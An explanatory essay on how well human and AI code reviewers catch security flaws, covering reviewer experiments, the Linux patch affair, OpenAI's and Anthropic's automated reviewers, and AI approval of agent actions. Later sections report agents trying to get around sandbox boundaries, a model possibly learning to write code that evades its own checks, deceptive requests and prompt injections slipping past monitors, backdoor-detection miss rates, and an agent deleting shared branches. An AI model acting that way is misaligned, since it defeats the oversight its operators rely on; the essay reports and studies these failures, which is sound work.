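In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. It had seven known flaws of three common types, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may come from how readily they report a flaw.

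These developers knew they were looking for security flaws. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request also has to check that the change works and that others can maintain it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review. Most developers did not immediately mention security when they described what they focus on during a review.

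### A familiar flaw and a less familiar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested what reviewers find when nobody mentions security. They recruited 146 participants online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. They told participants only that the study aimed to improve code review. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of code from a program that manages employees' holidays.

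Participants were randomly given one of two versions of the code, each of which failed to check some user input. Eighty people saw a version that put the user's text straight into a database query. This allows *SQL injection*, a standard textbook example of an attack, in which the text changes what the query does. The other 66 saw a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Noticing this takes no specialist knowledge, but the reviewer has to think of entering a negative number.

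The SQL injection flaw was much easier to find. Of the 80 people who could have found it, 52 did (65%), compared with 14 of 66 (21%) for the missing range check. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and about half of each group found it. So the people who missed the range check were probably not just careless.

The researchers then told all the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the missing range check, which brought the totals to 81% and 32%. One participant had at first been "looking mainly for good programming practices". People like this knew enough to find the flaw once they had a reason to look for it.

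The other 60 people missed their flaw twice, 45 of them in the group with the missing range check. Some said they lacked the knowledge, and others mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Real reviewers are rarely told that a flaw is present, so 32% probably overestimates how often they find a flaw of this kind.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

A project can ask its reviewers to think about security in every review, even though it can't tell them which changes contain flaws. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a request helps and whether adding a checklist helps further. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it wrote the user's password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers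 can break.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no special instruction. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and was given a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth received the same instruction and a checklist. The third group's checklist had 22 general items, and the fourth group's had 7 items chosen to fit this change.

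| Group | People | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across the three groups that received the instruction, about 46% found the logged password and 62% found the outdated method of protecting passwords. The checklists made no significant difference, although 32 of the 76 people who had one thought it helped. Most participants who had a checklist but missed the outdated method said they didn't know enough. A checklist can remind reviewers to check how the code protects passwords, but that doesn't help someone who believes MD5 is a sound choice, as one participant did.

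Braz and colleagues summarise the effect of the instruction by saying that it made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of percentages. Odds compare the number of people who found something with the number who didn't. The figure of eight matches the results for finding at least one of the two flaws:

- without the instruction, 8 people found at least one flaw and 25 found neither, so the odds were 8/25 = 0.32;
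- with the instruction, 84 people found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were 84/33 ≈ 2.55;
- the odds ratio is 2.55/0.32, or about 8.

The share of people who found at least one flaw tripled, from 24% to 72%. The share who found the outdated method also roughly tripled, from 21% to 62%. The share who found the logged password rose about fifteenfold, from 3% to 46%, but only one uninstructed person found it, and if two had, the ratio would have been half as large. The gain in percentage points is steadier, at 43 points for the logged password and 41 for the outdated method.

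The effect is large for an instruction that takes almost no effort to give, but it may be smaller in daily work. The participants were volunteers who reviewed one unfamiliar change. A maintainer knows the project better and has more reason to care about it, but also reviews one change after another and might stop noticing the instruction after many reviews. Braz and colleagues counted how many people found the flaws but did not report how many false alarms the instruction caused. The 2013 experiment suggests that false alarms may increase as more people find the flaws.

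### Adding more reviewers

A project can also ask more people to review each change. If each of *n* reviewers finds a certain flaw with probability *p*, and their results are independent, then all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to the logged password, using the rates from the 2022 experiment.

| Independent reviewers | No instruction (*p* = 0.03) | Security instruction (*p* = 0.46) |
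|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 46% |
| 2 | 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% | 1 − 0.54² = 70.8% |
| 3 | 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7% | 1 − 0.54³ = 84.3% |

It would take about 20 independent reviewers who had not been asked to think about security to match one who had. For a flaw that people rarely notice, asking one reviewer to think about security therefore helps far more than adding another reviewer.

The formula is too optimistic for most teams, because reviewers who work together tend to miss the same flaws. They learn from the same people and may all assume that somebody else handles security. An uninstructed participant in the 2022 experiment assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". If everyone on a team assumes this, adding another reviewer from that team helps very little.

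An invented example shows how large the difference can be. In half of all teams, the members have learned to check what goes into log files, and each finds the logged password 92% of the time. In the other half, nobody checks. A reviewer picked at random from all the teams still finds the flaw 46% of the time, as in the experiment. But two reviewers from the same team find it in only 0.5 × (1 − 0.08²) = 49.7% of cases, well short of the 70.8% expected if their chances of finding it were independent. Three reviewers from the same team find it in about 50% of cases, and adding more can't raise the rate above 50% because half of the teams never check.

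The size of the shortfall depends on how much teams differ. Let *P* be the probability that a member of a particular team finds the flaw, and let *p* be the average of *P* across teams. The probability that two teammates both miss it is the average of (1 − *P*)², which equals (1 − *p*)² plus the variance of *P*. The formula for independent reviewers omits the variance, which is about 0.21 in the example and accounts for the 21 points between 70.8% and 49.7%.

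Real teams are less extreme than this, but the experiments contain signs of shared blind spots. In the 2021 experiment, more than two thirds of the people who could have found the missing range check missed it even after a warning. In the 2022 experiment, about 20% of the instructed participants would have missed both flaws if finding one were independent of finding the other. The actual figure was 28%, which suggests that some reviewers are weaker on security in general. A project whose reviewers all have this weakness would gain little from adding another like them.

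### Which flaws reviewers missed at Chromium OS

Experiments with strangers' code don't show how well reviewers do on a project they know. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied past reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source operating system on which Google bases ChromeOS. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for security terms, read the likely matches, and found 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a security flaw. They then traced security bugs that the project had fixed later back to 374 reviews in which nobody had caught the flaw.

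These numbers do not mean that reviewers caught 58% of the flaws, because the researchers collected the two sets by different methods and neither set includes flaws that nobody has discovered yet. But comparing the sets can show which kinds of flaw reviewers tend to miss.

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
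| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Too little checking that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the program a reviewer has to understand. A dangerous function is visible in a single line. To notice faulty access control, the reviewer has to know how other parts of the program decide who may do what, and unchecked input may only become apparent when the program runs. The flaw in Trivy's build job was one of the harder kind to notice.

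The missing range check in the 2021 experiment was also a case of unchecked input, and most people overlooked it there too. However, most people found the SQL injection, which belongs to the same category. Even within a category, it evidently matters whether reviewers have seen the same mistake before.

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of which reviews caught a flaw. Reviewers were more likely to catch one when the review lasted longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to catch one when the change touched many directories. The odds were about 4.6 times as high when the author had labelled the change as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more careful.

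The number of reviewers made no significant difference. If reviewers missed flaws independently, adding more should have clearly helped, so this result is consistent with shared blind spots. The evidence is weak, though, because projects may assign more reviewers to their riskiest changes, which would hide a real benefit. Braz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which having more reviewers was associated with better security, and a study of the Chromium project that contradicts them.

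At Chromium OS, people who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or had less time for each review, or that security takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, participants who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better. The two results could both be true if regular practice helps but a heavy workload does harm, though neither study tested this.

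Review still seems worth doing. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

### Deliberately flawed patches for Linux

All of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, or flaws that experimenters planted to resemble them. Reviewers may catch deliberately hidden malicious flaws less often, since an attacker can choose a kind that reviewers tend to miss. Researchers have little direct evidence on this, partly because a realistic test requires deceiving reviewers.

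In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran such a test on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel developers propose changes by emailing each other patches. The researchers used two false names to send patches they intended to be flawed, to find out whether maintainers would accept them. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, published a report on the affair in May 2021. Lu (2021), one of the Minnesota researchers, quotes the report in full in the university's reply.

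The board lists five patches:

- Maintainers rejected or corrected three flawed patches. Two of them drew a first reply within about seven hours, and the other waited six days.
- Maintainers accepted a fourth patch, but it was correct. The researchers had meant it to be flawed and had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works.
- Maintainers ignored a fifth patch because they had already recognised the sender's name as false.

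The researchers say the ignored patch was a genuine fix, sent under a false name because of how they had set up their computer. The university therefore counts four patches in the study, one of them valid.

The board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended". Its members were judging their own community, but the university confirmed their findings except for an email address missing from the board's list. Reviewers caught all three patches, but three are too few to establish a high detection rate. Reviewers who caught only half of such patches would catch three in a row one time in eight. One of the three was a copy of an earlier bad patch that was well known enough to have inspired a conference talk.

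The affair also produced evidence about ordinary errors. In April 2021, the same university group sent some poor new patches, and many kernel developers assumed that the experiment had resumed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's work and began re-reviewing everything the university had contributed. The university says that the new patches and all those from before August 2020 were submitted in good faith.

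The developers re-examined 435 commits and found 349 correct. They judged that 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and other developers had already fixed or reversed another 25. So roughly 15% of the commits had contained an error that the original reviewers missed. The reviewers' miss rate can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody counted the faulty patches they had rejected. Many of the errors may also have had nothing to do with security. Still, dozens of unintentional mistakes had passed the same review process that stopped three deliberately flawed patches.

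The re-review took a lot of work, and Kroah-Hartman thanked over 80 developers for helping with it, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. It was also somewhat unfair, because one of his messages described commits from the university's addresses as submitted in bad faith, although most were honest work. Cook (2021), a member of the board, agreed on the kernel mailing list that the message should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones more clearly.

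### Consent and the withdrawn paper

Critics objected mainly that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and wasted their time. In one case, a reviewer took the sender for a beginner and explained how to correct a patch that the sender already knew was bad. The board found this "especially hurtful" from an educational institution, and said reviewers' time was the scarcest resource. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* reproduces part of an open letter in which the researchers apologised for using the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission".

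Readers debated the study's ethics in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One commenter, among four researchers who had complained to the conference that accepted the paper, wrote that wasted time counts as harm. He argued that such a study needs informed consent or, in rare cases, close oversight by an independent committee. The university's ethics board appears to have exempted the project from review.

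Another reader thought the outrage was exaggerated and compared the patches to the fake phishing emails employers send to test their staff. Someone replied that a senior person authorises those emails and that employees have usually agreed to such monitoring. This difference seems decisive, because nobody with authority over the kernel had agreed to a test.

Warning each reviewer would have spoiled the researchers' test, because a warning makes people look harder, as the 2021 experiment found. But a study can ask for consent without revealing its purpose. Braz and colleagues recruited people for a study of code review, revealed its focus on security only after the first review, and disclosed the flaw at the end. On a live project, the leaders could agree to a test in advance without telling individual reviewers when it would happen.

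The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the Minnesota paper in November 2020, and the researchers withdrew it on 26 April 2021. Its claims about detection would be poor evidence even without the withdrawal, because it presented the valid patch as a flawed one that maintainers had accepted. The board couldn't work out why the paper did this. According to LWN, the board recommended that the university review its patches internally before sending them, and planned to write a guide for researchers who work with the kernel community.

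### How people review agents' pull requests

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how people respond to code written by AI agents, which the experiments of 2013, 2021 and 2022 did not include. They started with 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in well-known GitHub projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A keyword search found 2,598 candidates. The researchers read these and identified 1,293 that were meant to improve security, for example by fixing a vulnerability or strengthening a login. For comparison, they found 634 security-related pull requests by people in the same projects.

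| Pull requests | Share merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours (about 7 minutes) |
| People, security | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Siddiq and colleagues interpret the lower merge rate and longer delay as signs that reviewers examine agents' security changes more closely. Comment counts give this some support, since agents' security changes received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for their other changes.

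Size explains most of the difference in merge rates, however. The researchers divided the agents' pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions. In the short and medium groups, projects merged about 86% of security changes and 84% of others, a difference that could easily be chance. Security changes did worse only in the group with the longest descriptions, at 53% against 60%. Merge rates in that group were lower for both kinds of change, and it contained three quarters of the security changes but only 29% of the others. The comparison with people's pull requests doesn't adjust for size, so size may explain part of that gap too.

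The delays also varied greatly between agents. OpenAI's Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests in the collection, and its median delay for changes unrelated to security was just over a minute. For Cognition's agent Devin, the median was nearly eight hours for changes unrelated to security and almost 24 hours for security changes.

A minute is too short to review anything but a trivial change. Developers start Codex themselves, so the person who merged the change may often be the one who asked for it, and may have read it before the pull request existed. In that case the change probably had no independent reviewer. GitHub doesn't let a person who asks Copilot for a change supply a required approval, but this rule only helps in projects that require approvals. Long delays are also hard to interpret, since a pull request may wait a day before anybody opens it.

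Siddiq and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Watanabe and colleagues, who compared pull requests by Claude Code and by people in 157 projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. More than half in each group were accepted without revision (54.9% for Claude Code and 58.5% for people). Reviewers in those projects seem to have treated Claude Code's work much like a colleague's.

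Merge rates and delays measure how cautious reviewers are, but a cautious reviewer can still miss a flaw. Siddiq and colleagues did not check whether the changes were correct, so their data don't show whether reviewers rejected sound pull requests or merged vulnerable ones. To measure recall, someone would have to identify the agents' flawed changes and count how many the reviewers stopped.

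## OpenAI's automated code reviewer and what AI review catches

Companies have started using AI models as reviewers because coding agents write more code than people can read. OpenAI's weekly pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, according to Srikanth's *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year, and that only 16% of its pull requests had been getting substantive review comments. In *harness engineering*, an OpenAI team that had agents write a product of about a million lines calls human time and attention its "one truly scarce resource".

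An AI reviewer can read every pull request without using human reviewers' time, but someone has to check each comment it posts. If the comments are often wrong, checking them uses up the attention the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

### A reviewer that searches the project and runs code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which the company trained as part of the models behind Codex. It reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and many engineers also run it before they open one. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

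Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the *diff*, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but some flaws don't show in a diff. Srikanth gives the example of a one-line change that renames a message one program sends to another. The change looks like tidying and the code still compiles, but any program that listens for the old name stops receiving the message. Human reviewers at Chromium OS also tended to miss flaws that depended on distant parts of the program.

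OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole project and run code to test whether a suspected problem is real. The company had people judge several versions on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, a general model, found many important problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. With access to the project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. A reviewer that runs proposed code needs the same isolation as a test job.

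The judgments behind this comparison are uncertain. In a talk with the same title as the December post, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had the same trouble with her own code, and once needed an hour to discover that a comment she had thought wrong was right.

### When a warning is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to gain precision, the share of warnings that are correct. They reasoned that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then protects nobody.

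False alarms are a problem with AI reviewers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in code that has none.

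OpenAI's rule is to show a warning only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. If *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, its value is

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *S* is the cost that a correct warning saves, *V* is the cost of a person checking it, and *F* is the further damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging this shows that a warning is worth showing when

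*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

The table shows the rule applied to an ordinary bug and to a rare catastrophic backdoor. All the figures for hours of work are invented.

| | Ordinary bug | Catastrophic backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by a correct warning (*S*) | 4 | 10,000 |
| Checking the warning (*V*) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Further damage from a false alarm (*F*) | 1 | 8 |
| Lowest *p* worth showing | 1.5 / 5 = 30% | 12 / 10,008 ≈ 0.12% |
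| Value of a warning with *p* = 1% | 0.04 − 0.5 − 0.99 = −1.45 | 100 − 4 − 7.92 = 88.08 |

With these numbers, a developer should see a suspected bug only if it is at least 30% likely to be real, but a suspected backdoor is worth investigating if the chance that it is real is at least about 1 in 830. A reviewer that applied the 30% threshold to everything would not report a 1% suspicion of a backdoor, although investigating it would be worth 88 hours of work. A reviewer tuned to developers' patience can therefore miss sabotage.

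A break-even threshold of 0.12% doesn't mean OpenAI should show its developers every suspicion above it. If every warning were exactly at that threshold, people would investigate about 830 false alarms, and spend nearly 10,000 hours doing so, for each backdoor they found. The formula treats each warning separately and leaves out the fatigue that builds up over hundreds of false alarms. It also assumes that the model can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, which seems doubtful for such a rare event.

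One option is to send warnings about ordinary bugs to the author of the change, and faint suspicions of sabotage to a small security team that expects most of them to be false. Datadog's malicious-change detector already reports to security staff.

A project can also vary the threshold by file, because OpenAI lets developers give the reviewer written instructions for a project or a folder within it. The maintainers of the invented calendar library could ask the reviewer to report every doubt about the release scripts but only serious bugs elsewhere. Srikanth tested such rules on changes known to break them. The reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to find with the rules and 58.3% without them. However, broad rules easily produced noise, and rules can only cover dangers that someone has already thought of.

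OpenAI strikes a different balance when it trains models to write code. It sets its automated checks to favour recall and accepts false alarms, which do much less harm when no developer has to read them.

A lower threshold helps only if the model has noticed something suspicious. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use models safely even if the models are working against their users, test reviewers on code with deliberate backdoors. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) evaluated six AI review systems on 208 attacks. The systems missed roughly 40% to 50% of the attacks when reviewing one pull request at a time.

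### What developers do with the comments

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of the reactions developers left on comments were positive.

These figures are better evidence of precision than of recall. An author who changes the code probably agreed with the comment, though some will accept a wrong suggestion and others will ignore a right one, as Trębacz nearly did. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about Codex's code, or that people take less trouble over code they didn't write. The 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment may have been sound, or may have contained flaws that the reviewer missed.

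In a separate experiment on recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They tested how many of these the newer reviewer found with different *budgets*, or limits on how much text it may produce while it works. Even with a small fraction of the budget used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. Their explanation is that writing a correct change takes a broad search, while a few well-chosen checks may be enough to refute a wrong one.

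Recall was consistently higher on code written by people, and it fell faster on AI-written code as the budget shrank. If a company gave its reviewer less time to save money, recall would therefore fall most on AI-written code, which people are also least likely to have read closely.

The experiment probably overstates the newer reviewer's general recall, because the test contained only problems that a previous model had already found. A flaw that both models miss could not have been in the test. Trębacz and colleagues also mention that the test doesn't count the newer reviewer's correct findings if nobody had made them before.

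Datadog came closer to testing recall on real failures. It reconstructed past pull requests that had contributed to incidents, ran Codex on them, and asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference. They said yes for more than 10 incidents, about 22% of those examined, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so the 22% is a gain on top of human review. The figure may be too high, because an engineer who knows how an incident ended can easily see the importance of a comment that a busy author would have dismissed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish the result. Even so, the engineers did not think the comments would have helped with nearly four in five of the incidents.

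Anthropic's reviewer takes longer on each change. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check each other's findings to filter out false alarms. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic introduced it, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, it reported problems 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but its precision may be below 99%, because an engineer who is unsure or in a hurry may not mark an incorrect finding.

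Results from two AI companies with large engineering teams may not carry over to an ordinary project. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 22,000 comments by 16 earlier tools in 178 GitHub projects and found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely. Developers were more likely to act on short comments that included code, and on reviews someone had requested. A maintainer who installs an AI reviewer and lets it comment on everything may get much less from it than OpenAI does.

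### The same model as writer and reviewer

Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. This weakens the fourth premise of the argument for review, that the reviewer is independent of the writer. A model that fails to identify a dangerous practice may use it when writing and approve it when reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues also consider a worse possibility, that the model might learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

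OpenAI says it has no clean way to measure whether its reviewer oversees Codex's code less effectively than people's. Instead, it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth acting on in pull requests from Codex and from people. So far the reviewer has remained "similarly effective", which OpenAI takes as a sign that oversight has not become meaningfully weaker.

This comparison could look reassuring even if the reviewer did overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Suppose it finds 60 serious flaws in 1,000 pull requests by people and 60 in 1,000 by Codex. If the human code contained 100 such flaws and Codex's contained 200, the reviewer's recall would be 60% on the human code and 30% on Codex's. The budget experiment comes closer to measuring recall, and there the reviewer did worse on Codex's code. The reviewer may share Codex's blind spots, or the remaining flaws in AI-written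 code may be harder to find.

How much do two models' mistakes overlap? Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called *error consistency*:

*k* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

Here *c*obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. If each model is right 90% of the time, *c*exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If *c*obs is 0.91, then *k* = (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent.

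Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models give and how confident they are. They found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. If the same holds for code, switching to another company's model provides less independence than it seems to, and will provide even less as models improve. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now old.

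Some of the bias comes simply from rating code in the conversation that produced it, which is easier to fix. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In a test on software fixes, ratings from a new conversation ranked a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when the model rated its fix in the same response that produced it. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code they had written after a prompt injection when they rated it in the original conversation rather than a new one. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

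A separate review session should avoid most of this effect, and OpenAI's reviewer presumably has one, since it works on finished pull requests. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found less benefit after planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and documentation. Reviews in a new session scored only slightly better than reviews in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance.

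Models may also prefer their own code because of its style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found one clear case, in which Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. This preference largely disappeared when the researchers gave all the code the same surface style. However, neither a new session nor a uniform style can give the model knowledge it lacks.

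A second model might supply it. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its difference from the writing model. A cheap outside model did no better than the writing model. The study is small and has a single author, who excluded some of his earlier records after finding them unreliable.

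*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations better by testing every pairing of two models on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the writer's solution, couldn't run anything, and had to return a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
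|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so review by the same model can help. When it reviewed Claude's work, it repaired 3 solutions and broke 13. A different reviewer can therefore do harm if it is weaker than the writer and can rewrite the code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviewers post comments that the author can reject, which limits such damage. Contest problems also come with a precise statement of what the program should do, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess.

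That guessing may be part of the independence problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside statement of what the code is for can only check the code against itself. A model that misunderstood the task when writing the code might then accept the same misunderstanding when reviewing it. Maintainers can reduce this risk with little effort by writing down what a change must and must not do before an agent starts, and giving that text to both the agent and the reviewer.

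### When people stop reading

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI had already begun to see this over-reliance, though it was not yet prominent. The company watches for flaws that get past review, and reports that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix.

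Relying too much on an AI reviewer could leave a project worse off than having none. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a maintainer finds 50% of serious flaws and an AI reviewer independently finds 40%. If both review every change, together they find 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. If the maintainer skips every change on which the AI reviewer has no comments, nobody else checks the changes it wrongly passes, and the project finds at most 40% of the flaws, fewer than the maintainer would find alone.

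It therefore matters whether an AI reviewer can approve a change or only comment on it. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't approve pull requests, and Srikanth describes Codex as "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals. GitHub, by contrast, offers an option to let Copilot supply a required approval.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which applies AI review to an agent's actions while it works. Previously, Codex had to stop and wait for a person whenever it needed to do something outside its sandbox, such as contact a website. With Auto-review, a second agent approves or denies the request (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

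OpenAI introduced the automated reviewer because people were bypassing approval prompts. Some switched to a mode with no sandbox. Others wrote permanent exceptions, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that starts Python, which can do almost anything.

The second agent bases its decision on what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the likely effects of the action. OpenAI says it should block actions including sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security settings and destroying data. OpenAI gives this decision to a separate agent with no other job because the main agent may try to get around the boundary to finish its task.

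Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In one illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of those (99%) and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore tested Auto-review on artificial cases it should deny. It stopped 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, for example by deleting something irreversibly. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections designed to steal data or run an attacker's code, and 90.2% when the test included injections designed to do other kinds of damage. OpenAI says most of the extra misses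 were too minor to matter.

OpenAI's formula helps explain why Auto-review can be wrong more often than the code reviewer. On a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review denied 0.9%. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and that Auto-review stops 90% of those. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly deny 90 and wrongly deny about 900, so only one denial in eleven would be right. Developers would not put up with a code reviewer that was wrong this often. But a wrong denial by Auto-review usually takes none of a person's time, because the agent receives the reason and finds another route more than half the time. Since false alarms do little harm, Auto-review can use a lower threshold for denying a request.

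Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving commands, and a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless. Auto-review also does not review actions inside the sandbox, including edits to build files.

### How people compare at approving actions

Anthropic has a similar system called auto mode. The company had kept a log of its agents' misbehaviour, including a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with the human approval it replaces, a comparison missing from OpenAI's figures.

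Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see. To find out how carefully they look, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

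The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it. Asking a person as well as the AI would have added very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

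Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

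Outside testers still got harmful actions past auto mode. In a two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

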